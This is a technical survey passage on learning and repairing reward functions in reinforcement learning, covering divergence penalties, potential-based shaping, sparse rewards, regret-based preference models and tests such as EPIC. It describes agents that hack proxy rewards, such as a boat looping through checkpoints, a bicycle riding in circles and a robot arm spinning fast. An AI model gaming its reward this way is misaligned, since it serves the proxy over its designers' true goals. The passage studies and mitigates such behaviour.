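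In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, residual reward models did poorly. Their version collects preferences only on trajectories from the policy it is training. In the gridworld, all of these headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones happened to pass more tomatoes on the way. The robot learned to value those tomatoes and never explored the other half of the grid. Cao and colleagues' priors, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object, don't usually leave the policy stuck like this. Residual reward models therefore suit a proxy that leads to real progress on the task, while PBRR is better suited to one that leads the agent somewhere useless, as long as a reference policy goes elsewhere.

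### Keeping the policy close to a reference instead

A designer can also leave the proxy as it is and limit how far the agent may go in optimising it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, introduced the assumption that Liu and colleagues later used, that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward wherever a reference policy goes. Average speed, for instance, is a good guide to commute times as long as people drive normally. They then maximise

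$$J(\pi, \hat r_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

where μ is a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and χ² again measures how much the two policies differ in this. The theory suggests a λ of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Their theorem also gives a lower limit on the true improvement over the reference. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it is

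$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where Δ is the improvement on the proxy. At r = 0.7, Δ = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the limit is about 0.18. The later bound by Liu and colleagues gives about 0.20 for the same numbers, under the same restriction to states and actions that the reference visits.

Companies that train language models already use a similar penalty, but it is based on the KL divergence between the two policies' actions, which are their choices of words. This can miss dangerous changes in longer tasks. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the reference, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. An occupancy measure would reflect this change because it includes the glucose levels. The χ² divergence also penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does.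 If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the penalty for that state grows with the ratio (1,000) under χ² but only with its logarithm (about 7) under KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues report the median true return over five seeds, with the best λ for each kind of penalty:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
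| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in every task. It closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference and the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about a tenth in the pandemic task. The best λ was chosen using the true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out is impossible in practice. They also found that the trained policies still visited some states that the reference never did, partly because the network that estimates the divergence was undertrained.

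A penalty like this needs no comparisons, but it depends on a reasonably good reference policy. In the boat race, suppose the slow finish is the reference, with a proxy return of 5. The fast finish has a return of 7 and a divergence term of 2, and looping has a return of 10 and a divergence term of 3. The fast finish beats the slow one only if 7 − 2λ > 5, which requires λ < 1. It beats looping only if 7 − 2λ > 10 − 3λ, which requires λ > 3, so no value of λ makes the boat choose the fast finish.

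Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens. In four gridworlds, they looked for a λ for which the ideal policy ranks above both a safe reference and a policy that hacks the reward. They used two kinds of divergence and two ways of adding randomness to the policies, for a total of 16 combinations with ten seeds each. No seed had a suitable λ in nine of the combinations, and all ten seeds had one in only two combinations. Because the test ranks three fixed policies, training with the penalty could still find a compromise better than the reference, as it did for Laidlaw and colleagues. The results still support Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' view that with a weak reference, the reward itself has to change. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own tests, PBRR beat the penalty on the unrepaired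 proxy, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalty's best form.

Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience instead. Their agent first learns a reward model from data without any reward hacking. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if the resulting behaviour scores worse under its current reward model. In seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward. Much of the protection came from the clean data, since freezing the initial reward model worked equally well in five of the seven. The filter can't remove an error already in the clean data. If the agent learned from that data that checkpoints are valuable, the filter won't discard experiences in which a boat loops through them forever.

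## What changes when rewards are sparse

The corridor's reward is sparse. Only two cells give a reward, so the steps in between are indirect evidence of a goal.

Researchers use "sparse" for three situations: a reward is non-zero at only a few states, a linear reward has only a few non-zero weights, or a person supplies only a few labels. One can occur without the others. For example, a reward for keeping a cup upright has a single non-zero weight but is given at every step, and someone could answer a million questions about a prize in one cell of a maze. A shortage of labels is mainly a problem of cost, which better questions can reduce. Reward at only a few states is harder to handle, because most behaviour then earns the same return whatever the goal is.

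Such a reward is also hard to learn from. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions 20 times in a row. It makes all 20 choices even after a mistake, and gets a reward only if every choice is correct. A robot that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every failed attempt gets zero reward, no matter how many choices were correct.

The number of rewarded states does not determine the difficulty, though. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), robots received −1 per step until they reached a goal. The resulting policies could beat those trained on dense rewards, even when measured by the dense rewards. How often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance was a good early sign of whether learning would succeed. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that adding rewards to a task can lower the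 success rate.

### Intermediate rewards and potentials

Designers often add intermediate rewards to guide the agent before it first reaches the goal, but agents can exploit these rewards. In a case that Ng and colleagues analysed, a simulated bicycle earned reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, because it was not penalised for riding away. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns a bonus each time it gets the ball, and these bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

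Suppose an agent starts at A in a corridor with cells A, B and C, followed by a goal worth 10 points. Without discounting, a bonus of 1 point for each step towards the goal makes the direct walk worth 13. An agent that shuttles between A and B collects 1 point every two steps, so after 28 steps it has 14 points, more than the direct walk earns, and has no reason to go to the goal.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, also charges the agent for going back. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, and each step from s to s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a trajectory of T steps, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

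$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that A has −3, B −2, C −1 and the goal 0. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are:

| Step | Bonus | Discounted, direct walk | Discounted, with one step back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B to A | −0.7 | | −0.63 |
| A to B again | 1.2 | | 0.972 |
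| B to C | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.802 |
| C to the goal | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 |

The bonus adds exactly 3 points to every route from A to the goal, so it cannot change which route is best. A designer who chooses the potential badly, for example by getting the distances wrong, may slow the agent down but will not change the best policy.

This guarantee requires every end state to have zero potential. In the original corridor, suppose the left prize is worth 100 and the right one 95, and the potential is minus the distance to the right prize. If the left prize keeps its potential of −8, going left adds −8 + 6 = −2 to the total and going right adds 6. The totals become 98 and 101, so the agent goes right, to the smaller prize.

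Ng and colleagues also showed how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that potential-based rewards sped up learning on a simulated humanoid robot only marginally more than ordinary intermediate rewards did, but were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

### A missing goal shows only where paths part

When rewards are sparse, a coach that knows the whole reward can explain it easily but has trouble detecting that someone is unaware of part of it. Suppose the walker first goes three steps up a hallway and only then turns left towards the +10 or right towards the +100. As before, 10% of walkers have never heard of the +100, and they step left with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the others. Both kinds of walker behave the same way in the hallway, so after three steps the coach still puts the probability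 that this walker is unaware at 10%. The first step left raises that to 50%, but if the +10 is one step past the fork, that step also ends the walk, and it is too late for the coach to mention the +100.

A coach can avoid this by deciding before the fork whether to warn the walker. An unaware walker loses about 90 points, so a warning is worth about 0.1 × 90 = 9 points on average, and the coach should give it if the interruption loses fewer points than that. Alternatively, the coach can make people reveal a choice before it takes effect, as the staging area did in the Sudoku experiment.

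Some gaps never appear in the list of reward components. Suppose the right prize is behind a locked door and the walker doesn't know that the key is in the hallway. Picking up the key earns nothing, so a coach that can mention only rewards can't tell the walker about it. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* studied learning agents in tasks with such unrewarded subgoals. Leading methods that look for subgoals failed to find them and did no better than general-purpose methods. The policies also depended heavily on how far the subgoal was from the eventual reward.

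### Many dense rewards behind one goal

Potential-based shaping makes inverse reinforcement learning harder because any potential turns the single reward at the goal into a dense reward that produces the same behaviour. This is one source of the partial identifiability discussed earlier. For example, an observer who sees someone walk to the right prize cannot tell whether they want the prize or enjoy each step towards it.

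One could assume that the true reward is sparse and pick the candidate with the fewest non-zero entries. The +100 for reaching the right prize needs one non-zero entry. The alternative from earlier, which rewards stepping right at the start and penalises stepping back, needs two, so this rule picks the reward for reaching the prize. If a one-way door prevents anyone from stepping back, both rewards need only one entry, and the rule can't distinguish between them.

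Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a different kind of sparsity to choose among rewards. They let rewards change over time, for example when a thirsty animal stops exploring and heads for water, but assume that such changes are rare. Among all the time-varying rewards that explain a policy, they look for one with the fewest switches.

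Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last time step. It finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, starts a new stretch where that fails, and repeats. They proved that this gives the minimum number of switches in polynomial time. Extending each stretch as far as possible never adds a switch later, because a stretch that one reward can explain stays explainable when it gets shorter.

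Another approach is for rewards built from a few unknown features. It stacks the rewards for all time steps into a matrix and searches for one of low rank, so that every column combines the same few patterns. Minimising rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

Both methods did well when given the exact policy. In a five-by-five gridworld with 50 time steps, the first method recovered all five switches in the reward. From demonstrations, it needed 8 million trajectories to recover all five. It found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Small errors in the estimated policy destroy exact sparsity, so the method has to accept any reward within a margin of error. With little data, a nearly constant reward fits within that margin.

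The test of the second method is closer to the problem of sparse goals, because its true reward had two features, one non-zero only at home and the other only at the water. The method recovered both without being given their locations. In two altered grids, one with new walls and one with sticky cells, the recovered rewards explained the true agent's behaviour better than those from two earlier methods. But neither assumption penalises rewards that are non-zero at many states; for example, a constant bonus for every cell adds no switches.

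A learner that assumes few states are rewarded could use the priors in *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025). One puts all the reward at a single random state. Another draws a number of goals k, then draws k states and a weight for each. The paper uses these priors to prepare agents for rewards they will receive later, not to infer rewards from behaviour.

Sparsity can also make demonstrations more informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) explains behaviour as a series of subgoals. In random environments with 100 states, its methods could reproduce the expert's policy from very few demonstrations when few states carried a reward, because a few subgoals then summarised all of the expert's behaviour. Some of the methods performed much worse as more states carried rewards.

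### A planner that never finds the goal

Inverse reward design interprets a proxy reward through the behaviour it produces, so the robot has to work out that behaviour by planning. If the proxy is sparse, the planner may never find the goal. The consequences of this are inferred from the method's formula, and no experiment has tested them directly.

If the planner fails on every proxy reward the designer could have written, all of them appear to produce the same aimless behaviour. The designer's choice then looks equally likely under every true reward, so the robot learns nothing from it.

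The problem is worse when the planner fails on some proxies but not others. Suppose the goal is worth either 3 or 0 to the designer, with equal probability, and β = 1. She can write a reward for reaching the goal, the same reward with helpful intermediate bonuses, or a reward for standing still. She writes the first. If the robot's planner can solve the task with that reward, the robot assigns a 59% probability to her wanting the goal. If the planner reaches the goal only with the bonuses, that probability falls to 12%, because the robot expects a designer who wants the goal to include them. But she may have left them out because her own agent, which she trained for longer, reached the goal every time without them.

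Exact planning avoids this in a small gridworld. In larger tasks, recordings of the agents that the designer approved would again help. Vasan and colleagues' early indicator also suggests a warning sign that is easy to check. If the planner's initial policy almost never reaches the goal, the robot should be wary of assuming that the designer wanted whatever the planner produces.

### Comparisons that miss the goal

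Preference comparisons have a similar problem. If 1% of trajectory segments reach the goal and the rest earn nothing, a random pair differs in return only when exactly one of the two reaches it, which happens in about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). A person who judged by return alone would have to guess in about 980 of 1,000 comparisons.

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each answer gives at most one bit of information, and that an answer picked at random gives none. Their method chooses questions by expected information, as active inverse reward design does. With a neural-network reward, this requires many plausible versions of the network, so they track uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters, where sampling new versions takes little compute. In simulated control tasks, the method needed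 no more answers than four alternative methods and ran much faster. But it cannot select a segment that reaches the goal if none of the available segments do. A reference policy that sometimes reaches the goal, as in preference-based reward repair, would supply some.

People don't judge by return alone, however. Shown one walker heading for the prize and another heading away from it, most would prefer the first, although neither has earned anything yet. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment σ from state s₀ to state s_n is

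$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

where V* is the return of the best policy from that state onwards. The regret model puts negated regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed reward.

Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1. The start is six steps from the +100, so V* is 94 there and 96 two steps further right. Walking those two steps right has a regret of 94 − (−2 + 96) = 0, while walking them back has a regret of 96 − (−2 + 94) = 4. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so a person who compared summed rewards would be indifferent. Under the regret model with β = 1, they prefer the segment that moves right 98% of the time.

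A learner that assumes preferences depend on summed reward explains this preference by placing reward along the way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that this learner learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is how much each action loses compared with the best one. In the corridor, a step right has an advantage of 0 and an ordinary step left has an advantage of −2.

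Mistaking the advantage for the reward is less harmful than it sounds. The advantage equals the true reward shaped with V* as the potential. For the first step right, this gives −1 + 95 − 94 = 0. Using the advantage as the reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the agent guidance at every step. In Knox and colleagues' gridworlds, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

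The trouble is that comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the advantage completely. Adding the same number to every step leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, but it matters in a task that ends at a goal:

| Added to every step | Step right | Step left | One step right and back | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes to the +100 |
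| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Shuttles forever |
| −30 | −30 | −32 | −62 | Hurries to the +10 to end the walk |

Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the learned numbers as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated preferences, and in 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent did better. A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward after the end. In the corridor, a segment with the last step right and one step of waiting would then be as good as one with two steps right, which fits only if the added constant is zero. In their tests, this moved the learned numbers closer to the right level but did not fully correct them.

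Taking the best-scoring action directly avoids the problem of the constant, but it does not make the advantage a reward. If a glass wall is added just to the right of the start, going left for the +10 becomes best. The old advantages still give 0 for pushing right and a total of −86 for going left, so the robot pushes against the glass. It would need the underlying reward to adapt.

The evidence that people judge by regret comes from 1,812 preferences that 50 people gave about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for each move. The regret model fitted the preferences modestly better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. This is equivalent to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 57% instead of 54%. Rewards learned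 with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with fewer than about 100 preferences, but rewards learned with either model always did with about 180 or more.

Knox and colleagues also collected part of the data specifically to improve the summed-reward model, which led to driving worse than random without those pairs. However, they had taught every participant the reward in dollars, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise good play. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model that accounts for what a segment leads to but requires less knowledge from the person judging it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret view to language models, on the grounds that people judge partial reasoning by where it seems to be going.

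Asking about whole trajectories makes the choice of model less important. If actions have deterministic outcomes, and two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, their difference in regret equals their difference in return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole trajectories for a similar reason, and accepted that this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

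### One label for a whole trajectory

Many datasets record only whether an attempt succeeded or what its final score was. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) concludes that learning from such labels is not inherently harder than learning from a reward at every step, as long as the data cover enough behaviour. That comparison ignores factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how large they are. With n trajectories of H steps, each step's reward between 0 and 1, their algorithm loses at most about

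$$H^2\sqrt{C/n}$$

compared with the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often the data do. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on H and n in the worst case. A reward at every step would save one factor of H. For a task of 100 steps, the loss could therefore be 100 times as large, and matching the old precision could take 10,000 times as many trajectories. Preference comparisons have the same dependence on H.

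This difficulty comes from not knowing which steps contributed to the total reward. When it is known that only the last step can have a nonzero reward, the trajectory's label is that step's reward.

Learning is much harder when success requires every step to be right and nobody can tell which step went wrong. Ren and Xie proved that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories. In the task with 20 choices, random data include each correct choice in half of all trajectories, so C is only 2. But only about one trajectory in a million gets every choice right, and the rest are all labelled zero.

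Rewards learned from comparisons can also vary too little between steps to guide an agent. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a standard method gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment. They attribute this to the loss, which only requires the preferred segment to have a higher total reward. Their method uses a demonstration to decide which steps matter. It gives each step a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the step's distance from the most similar step in the demonstration and τ controls how sharply the weights differ.

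With one demonstration and 100 preference labels, this method succeeded in 62% of attempts on average across eight simulated robot tasks, compared with 45% for the standard method and 54% for the best of the other four methods that used no demonstration. With 200 labels, the figures were 69%, 42% and 56%. However, the weighting can give too little weight to serious mistakes, because they don't resemble anything in a good demonstration. If three steps have distances of 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the last gets only 9% of the weight, even though it may be the step where the robot dropped the cup.

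Other recent work estimates progress from recordings. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge how far each attempt got and when it first got there. Across five simulated surgical tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for robots rewarded by how well images matched a description. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses only final outcomes to learn the probability of eventual success at each step, and reports success rates 20–26% higher on real robots.

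An agent that receives such a probability as reward at each step could wait for ten steps at a probability of 0.9 and collect 9 points, more than the 1 point for finishing. If it receives the change in probability instead, waiting adds nothing and finishing adds 0.1. Rewarding the change is a potential-based bonus, apart from discounting and the value at the end.

### What demonstrations add

Demonstrations can help an agent reach a goal it would almost never find alone. Suppose someone shows the robot one success in the task with 20 choices. The robot can practise from the point just before the last choice, then from one choice earlier, and so on. Each stage takes about two attempts, so the robot needs around 40 attempts instead of a million. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this method of working outwards from the goal, and *FlashRFCL* (2026) combines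 it with demonstrations in fast simulators. The method requires an environment that can start the robot partway through the task.

*Fill in the Blanks* (2025) uses demonstrations to estimate the value of the states they visit, then trains the agent towards those estimates. Even a clumsy demonstration can help. With γ = 0.9, if someone takes 12 steps to reach the +100 instead of 6, the start's estimated value is 31 instead of 59. This is too low but still well above the 9 for going left. In simple environments, the method worked with demonstrations that varied in number and quality.

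The demonstrator's errors matter more if the learner treats the demonstrations as the definition of success. A robot that keeps the original reward will eventually prefer a shorter route if each step is penalised, but one that learns its reward from the demonstrations may value the demonstrator's detour too. Successful demonstrations also provide little information about what failure looks like. *DenseReward* (2026) generates failures and recoveries in simulation, and its predictions of progress got worse without the failures. *Robometer* (2026) also includes failed attempts among its roughly one million trajectories and learns partly by comparing trajectories.

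Keeping the original reward does not help the robot find a goal that the demonstrator left out. If the demonstrator knows only about the +10, the robot practises near the left prize and soon reaches it every time. The +100 is still part of its reward, but the robot is now even less likely to find it than when it wandered at random.

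## Checking a repaired reward before relying on it

A repaired reward usually agrees with the evidence used to repair it, because the learner adjusted it to fit. That agreement is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel with the customer, with a neighbour or out in the rain, and the customer prefers these in that order. The repair used two comparisons, in which the customer preferred getting the parcel in person to each of the other outcomes. A reward that ranks in-person delivery first but the rain above the neighbour agrees with both comparisons. With that reward, the robot hands over the parcel when the customer is home, but leaves it in the rain when the customer is out. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives an abstract version of this example.

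Some methods infer a reward that agrees perfectly with a person's answers even when the person answers carelessly. Shi and Knox keep the number of preference questions small by choosing each one to cut the set of possible reward weights roughly in half. Suppose the method is estimating how much a passenger would pay to save a minute, up to $1, and the true value is 60 cents. If the passenger mistakenly says that a minute is worth less than 50 cents, correct answers to the next four questions narrow the range to between 47 and 50 cents. That range excludes the true value but agrees with all five answers. Asking the first question again would expose the mistake, but the method never repeats a question.

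### Fresh comparisons

The easiest check is to collect new comparisons and count how many the reward predicts correctly. A low score shows that the reward overfitted its training data or was learned from too little of it. A high score is less informative, because the new comparisons may leave out the same things as the old ones. For example, more comparisons that involve only the customer and the rain would never show that the delivery robot's reward undervalues the neighbour.

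The feeding and reaching rewards that Tien and colleagues learned had this problem. In their third task, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The learned reward predicted 92.8% of new comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. Some rewards with over 99% accuracy still led to bad policies, and in some cases behaviour got worse as accuracy on held-out comparisons rose.

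It is more revealing to compare the behaviour that the repaired reward produces with behaviour already known to be decent. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave 277 to the policy trained on it and 124 to the policy trained on the true reward. The true reward gave them −27 and 129. A person who watched both would have preferred the policy trained on the true reward, so the learned reward ranked them wrongly. If the learned reward had scored that policy higher, the fault would have been in the training, which would have failed to find good behaviour. A designer who lacks the true reward can run the same test with trajectories from an older controller.

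### Retraining and longer training

A reward that works for the policy trained alongside it may fail for a new policy trained from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze learned rewards and trained new, randomly initialised policies on them. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of preference comparisons, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. Their explanation is that a well-trained policy mostly runs well, so the comparisons contain little information about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with.

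McKinney and colleagues found another cause in a gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies seldom visited the outer room, and a neural network can give high rewards to unfamiliar states for no good reason. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well in both cases, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. These environments are simple, though, and how long the original policy was trained made no significant difference in the gridworlds.

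Checking a repaired reward requires retraining more than one policy, each from a new start. If the reward fails for one start in five, testing one policy misses the fault 80% of the time, testing five misses it 33% of the time, and testing ten misses it 11% of the time.

Longer training reveals errors that appear only once a policy is well optimised. The glucose reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired passed the retraining test but failed when training ran longer. The test should therefore train a policy for longer than the final policy will be trained. Someone also has to judge the behaviour of versions of the policy saved during training, because the learned reward can keep rising while the behaviour gets worse.

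### Changed environments and human review

Testing the delivery robot when the customer is out would reveal the wrong ranking immediately. Changing the effects of actions can also reveal a difference between two rewards. Two of Gleave and colleagues' gridworld rewards lead to the same best path if every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor, one of them favours a detour that loses 1 point and avoids the risk of slipping off a cliff and losing 4. A designer who can't think of revealing environments can have the robot propose them, as He and Dragan do.

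A reward can also pass such a test by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward learned in a gridworld. When the experimenters added a second goal to the gridworld, the learned reward's values were badly distorted, but policies trained on it still earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward. In another altered environment, the same reward would have led to a return of zero.

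A person who watches the resulting behaviour can spot faults that nobody thought to test for. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast instead of moving to the target. In the test data, the learned reward was correctly lower for a folded arm than for a successful reach, but it also increased with speed. A viewer would notice the spinning at once and could trace it to the learner's inputs, which included joint speeds even though the true reward doesn't depend on them. Performance improved as Tien and colleagues removed such inputs.

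### Comparing two reward functions directly

Researchers can also compare two reward functions without training a policy. Before comparing them, Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) removes differences in potential-based shaping and scale, which don't affect the best policy.

Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from state s to a randomly chosen state, including states that s can't reach in one step, and let $\bar m$ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical version:

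$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose a corridor has cells A and B followed by a goal, and γ = 1. A sparse reward gives 6 for stepping into the goal. A shaped reward adds the change in potential to the sparse reward, where the potential is −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal. Under the sparse reward, m is 2 everywhere, because one random step in three ends at the goal. Under the shaped reward, m is 3 at A, 2 at B and 1 at the goal. The average $\bar m$ is 2 for both.

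| Step | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Canonical sparse reward | Canonical shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0 + 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 | 1 + 2 − 3 − 2 = −2 |
| B to A | 0 | −1 | 0 + 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 | −1 + 3 − 2 − 2 = −2 |
| B to the goal | 6 | 7 | 6 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 4 | 7 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 4 |

The canonical rewards are identical, so the distance is 0.

In a maze where a point has to get round a wall, Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well new policies trained on it would do. Rewards learned from numerical labels or preference comparisons were within 0.07 of the true reward and led to near-expert returns of about −5.5. Two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained on them scored about −27 and −31. The policies trained alongside these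 two rewards had scored about −5, so their scores did not reveal the problem. The distances also predicted returns well in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

A small distance can still hide a serious fault. A bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal, with no charge for going back, can lead an agent to shuttle between A and B. But over the three steps in the table, adding this bonus to the sparse reward produces a distance of only about 0.02. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss in true return is at most

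$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K is large if the policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen set. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600. The limit also works in only one direction. A large distance may be harmless, for example in an environment where actions make no difference.

The distance does not account for states missing from the chosen transitions. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from random exploration, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was, at a distance of 0.017, but policies trained on it scored −30. Mixing random exploration with expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert got past a wall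 and random moves then led to the spot.

A bigger obstacle is that EPIC needs the true reward, which a designer repairing a reward does not have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They argue that a larger cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This fails if all the rewards come from evidence with the same gap. *STARC* (2023) has since placed EPIC in a general framework for measuring distances between reward functions.

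### Acting when several rewards remain possible

If several rewards pass every check, a designer can ask whether their differences matter for the decision at hand. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) provide an algorithm for this, Rob-ReL, which estimates how much more a person values one policy than another. Each demonstration or comparison rules out some rewards, and Rob-ReL finds the smallest and largest difference in return between the two policies under the rewards that remain. It returns the midpoint to minimise the worst-case error, which is at most half the range.

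In one simulation, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and her true preference for one driving policy over another is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the remaining reward functions give values for this preference from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint is 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82. Most methods choose one of the remaining reward functions arbitrarily, which could have led to an error of 1.64.

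The range includes zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. A designer could use the same calculation to decide whether to replace an old controller with a policy trained on a repaired reward. If even the smallest difference favours the new policy, the remaining uncertainty does not affect the decision. Otherwise, the designer needs more feedback. The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on a feature that none of the candidate rewards include.

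### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

Most designers check a reward by training an agent on it, watching the result and adjusting the reward's values. Booth and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They also had 30 people from four US research universities, 17 of them PhD students, write rewards for a hungry agent. Each person had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings.

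A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough, because all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other incentives. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, yet 53% of the rewards they submitted failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

Fifteen of 22 participants (68%) passed over a reward that scored at least 20,000 points higher, with any of three standard algorithms, than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues concluded that these participants had overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The 68% may be too high, because average scores over ten training runs could differ by 20,000 partly by chance. In a related test with 30 runs, Booth and colleagues' conservative 90%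 bounds on an average were about 88,000 points wide.

In larger experiments, which provide stronger evidence, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations between the rankings from pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward tuned with one algorithm therefore needs to be checked by training new agents with another algorithm, as well as from new random starts. However, these results all come from one small gridworld.

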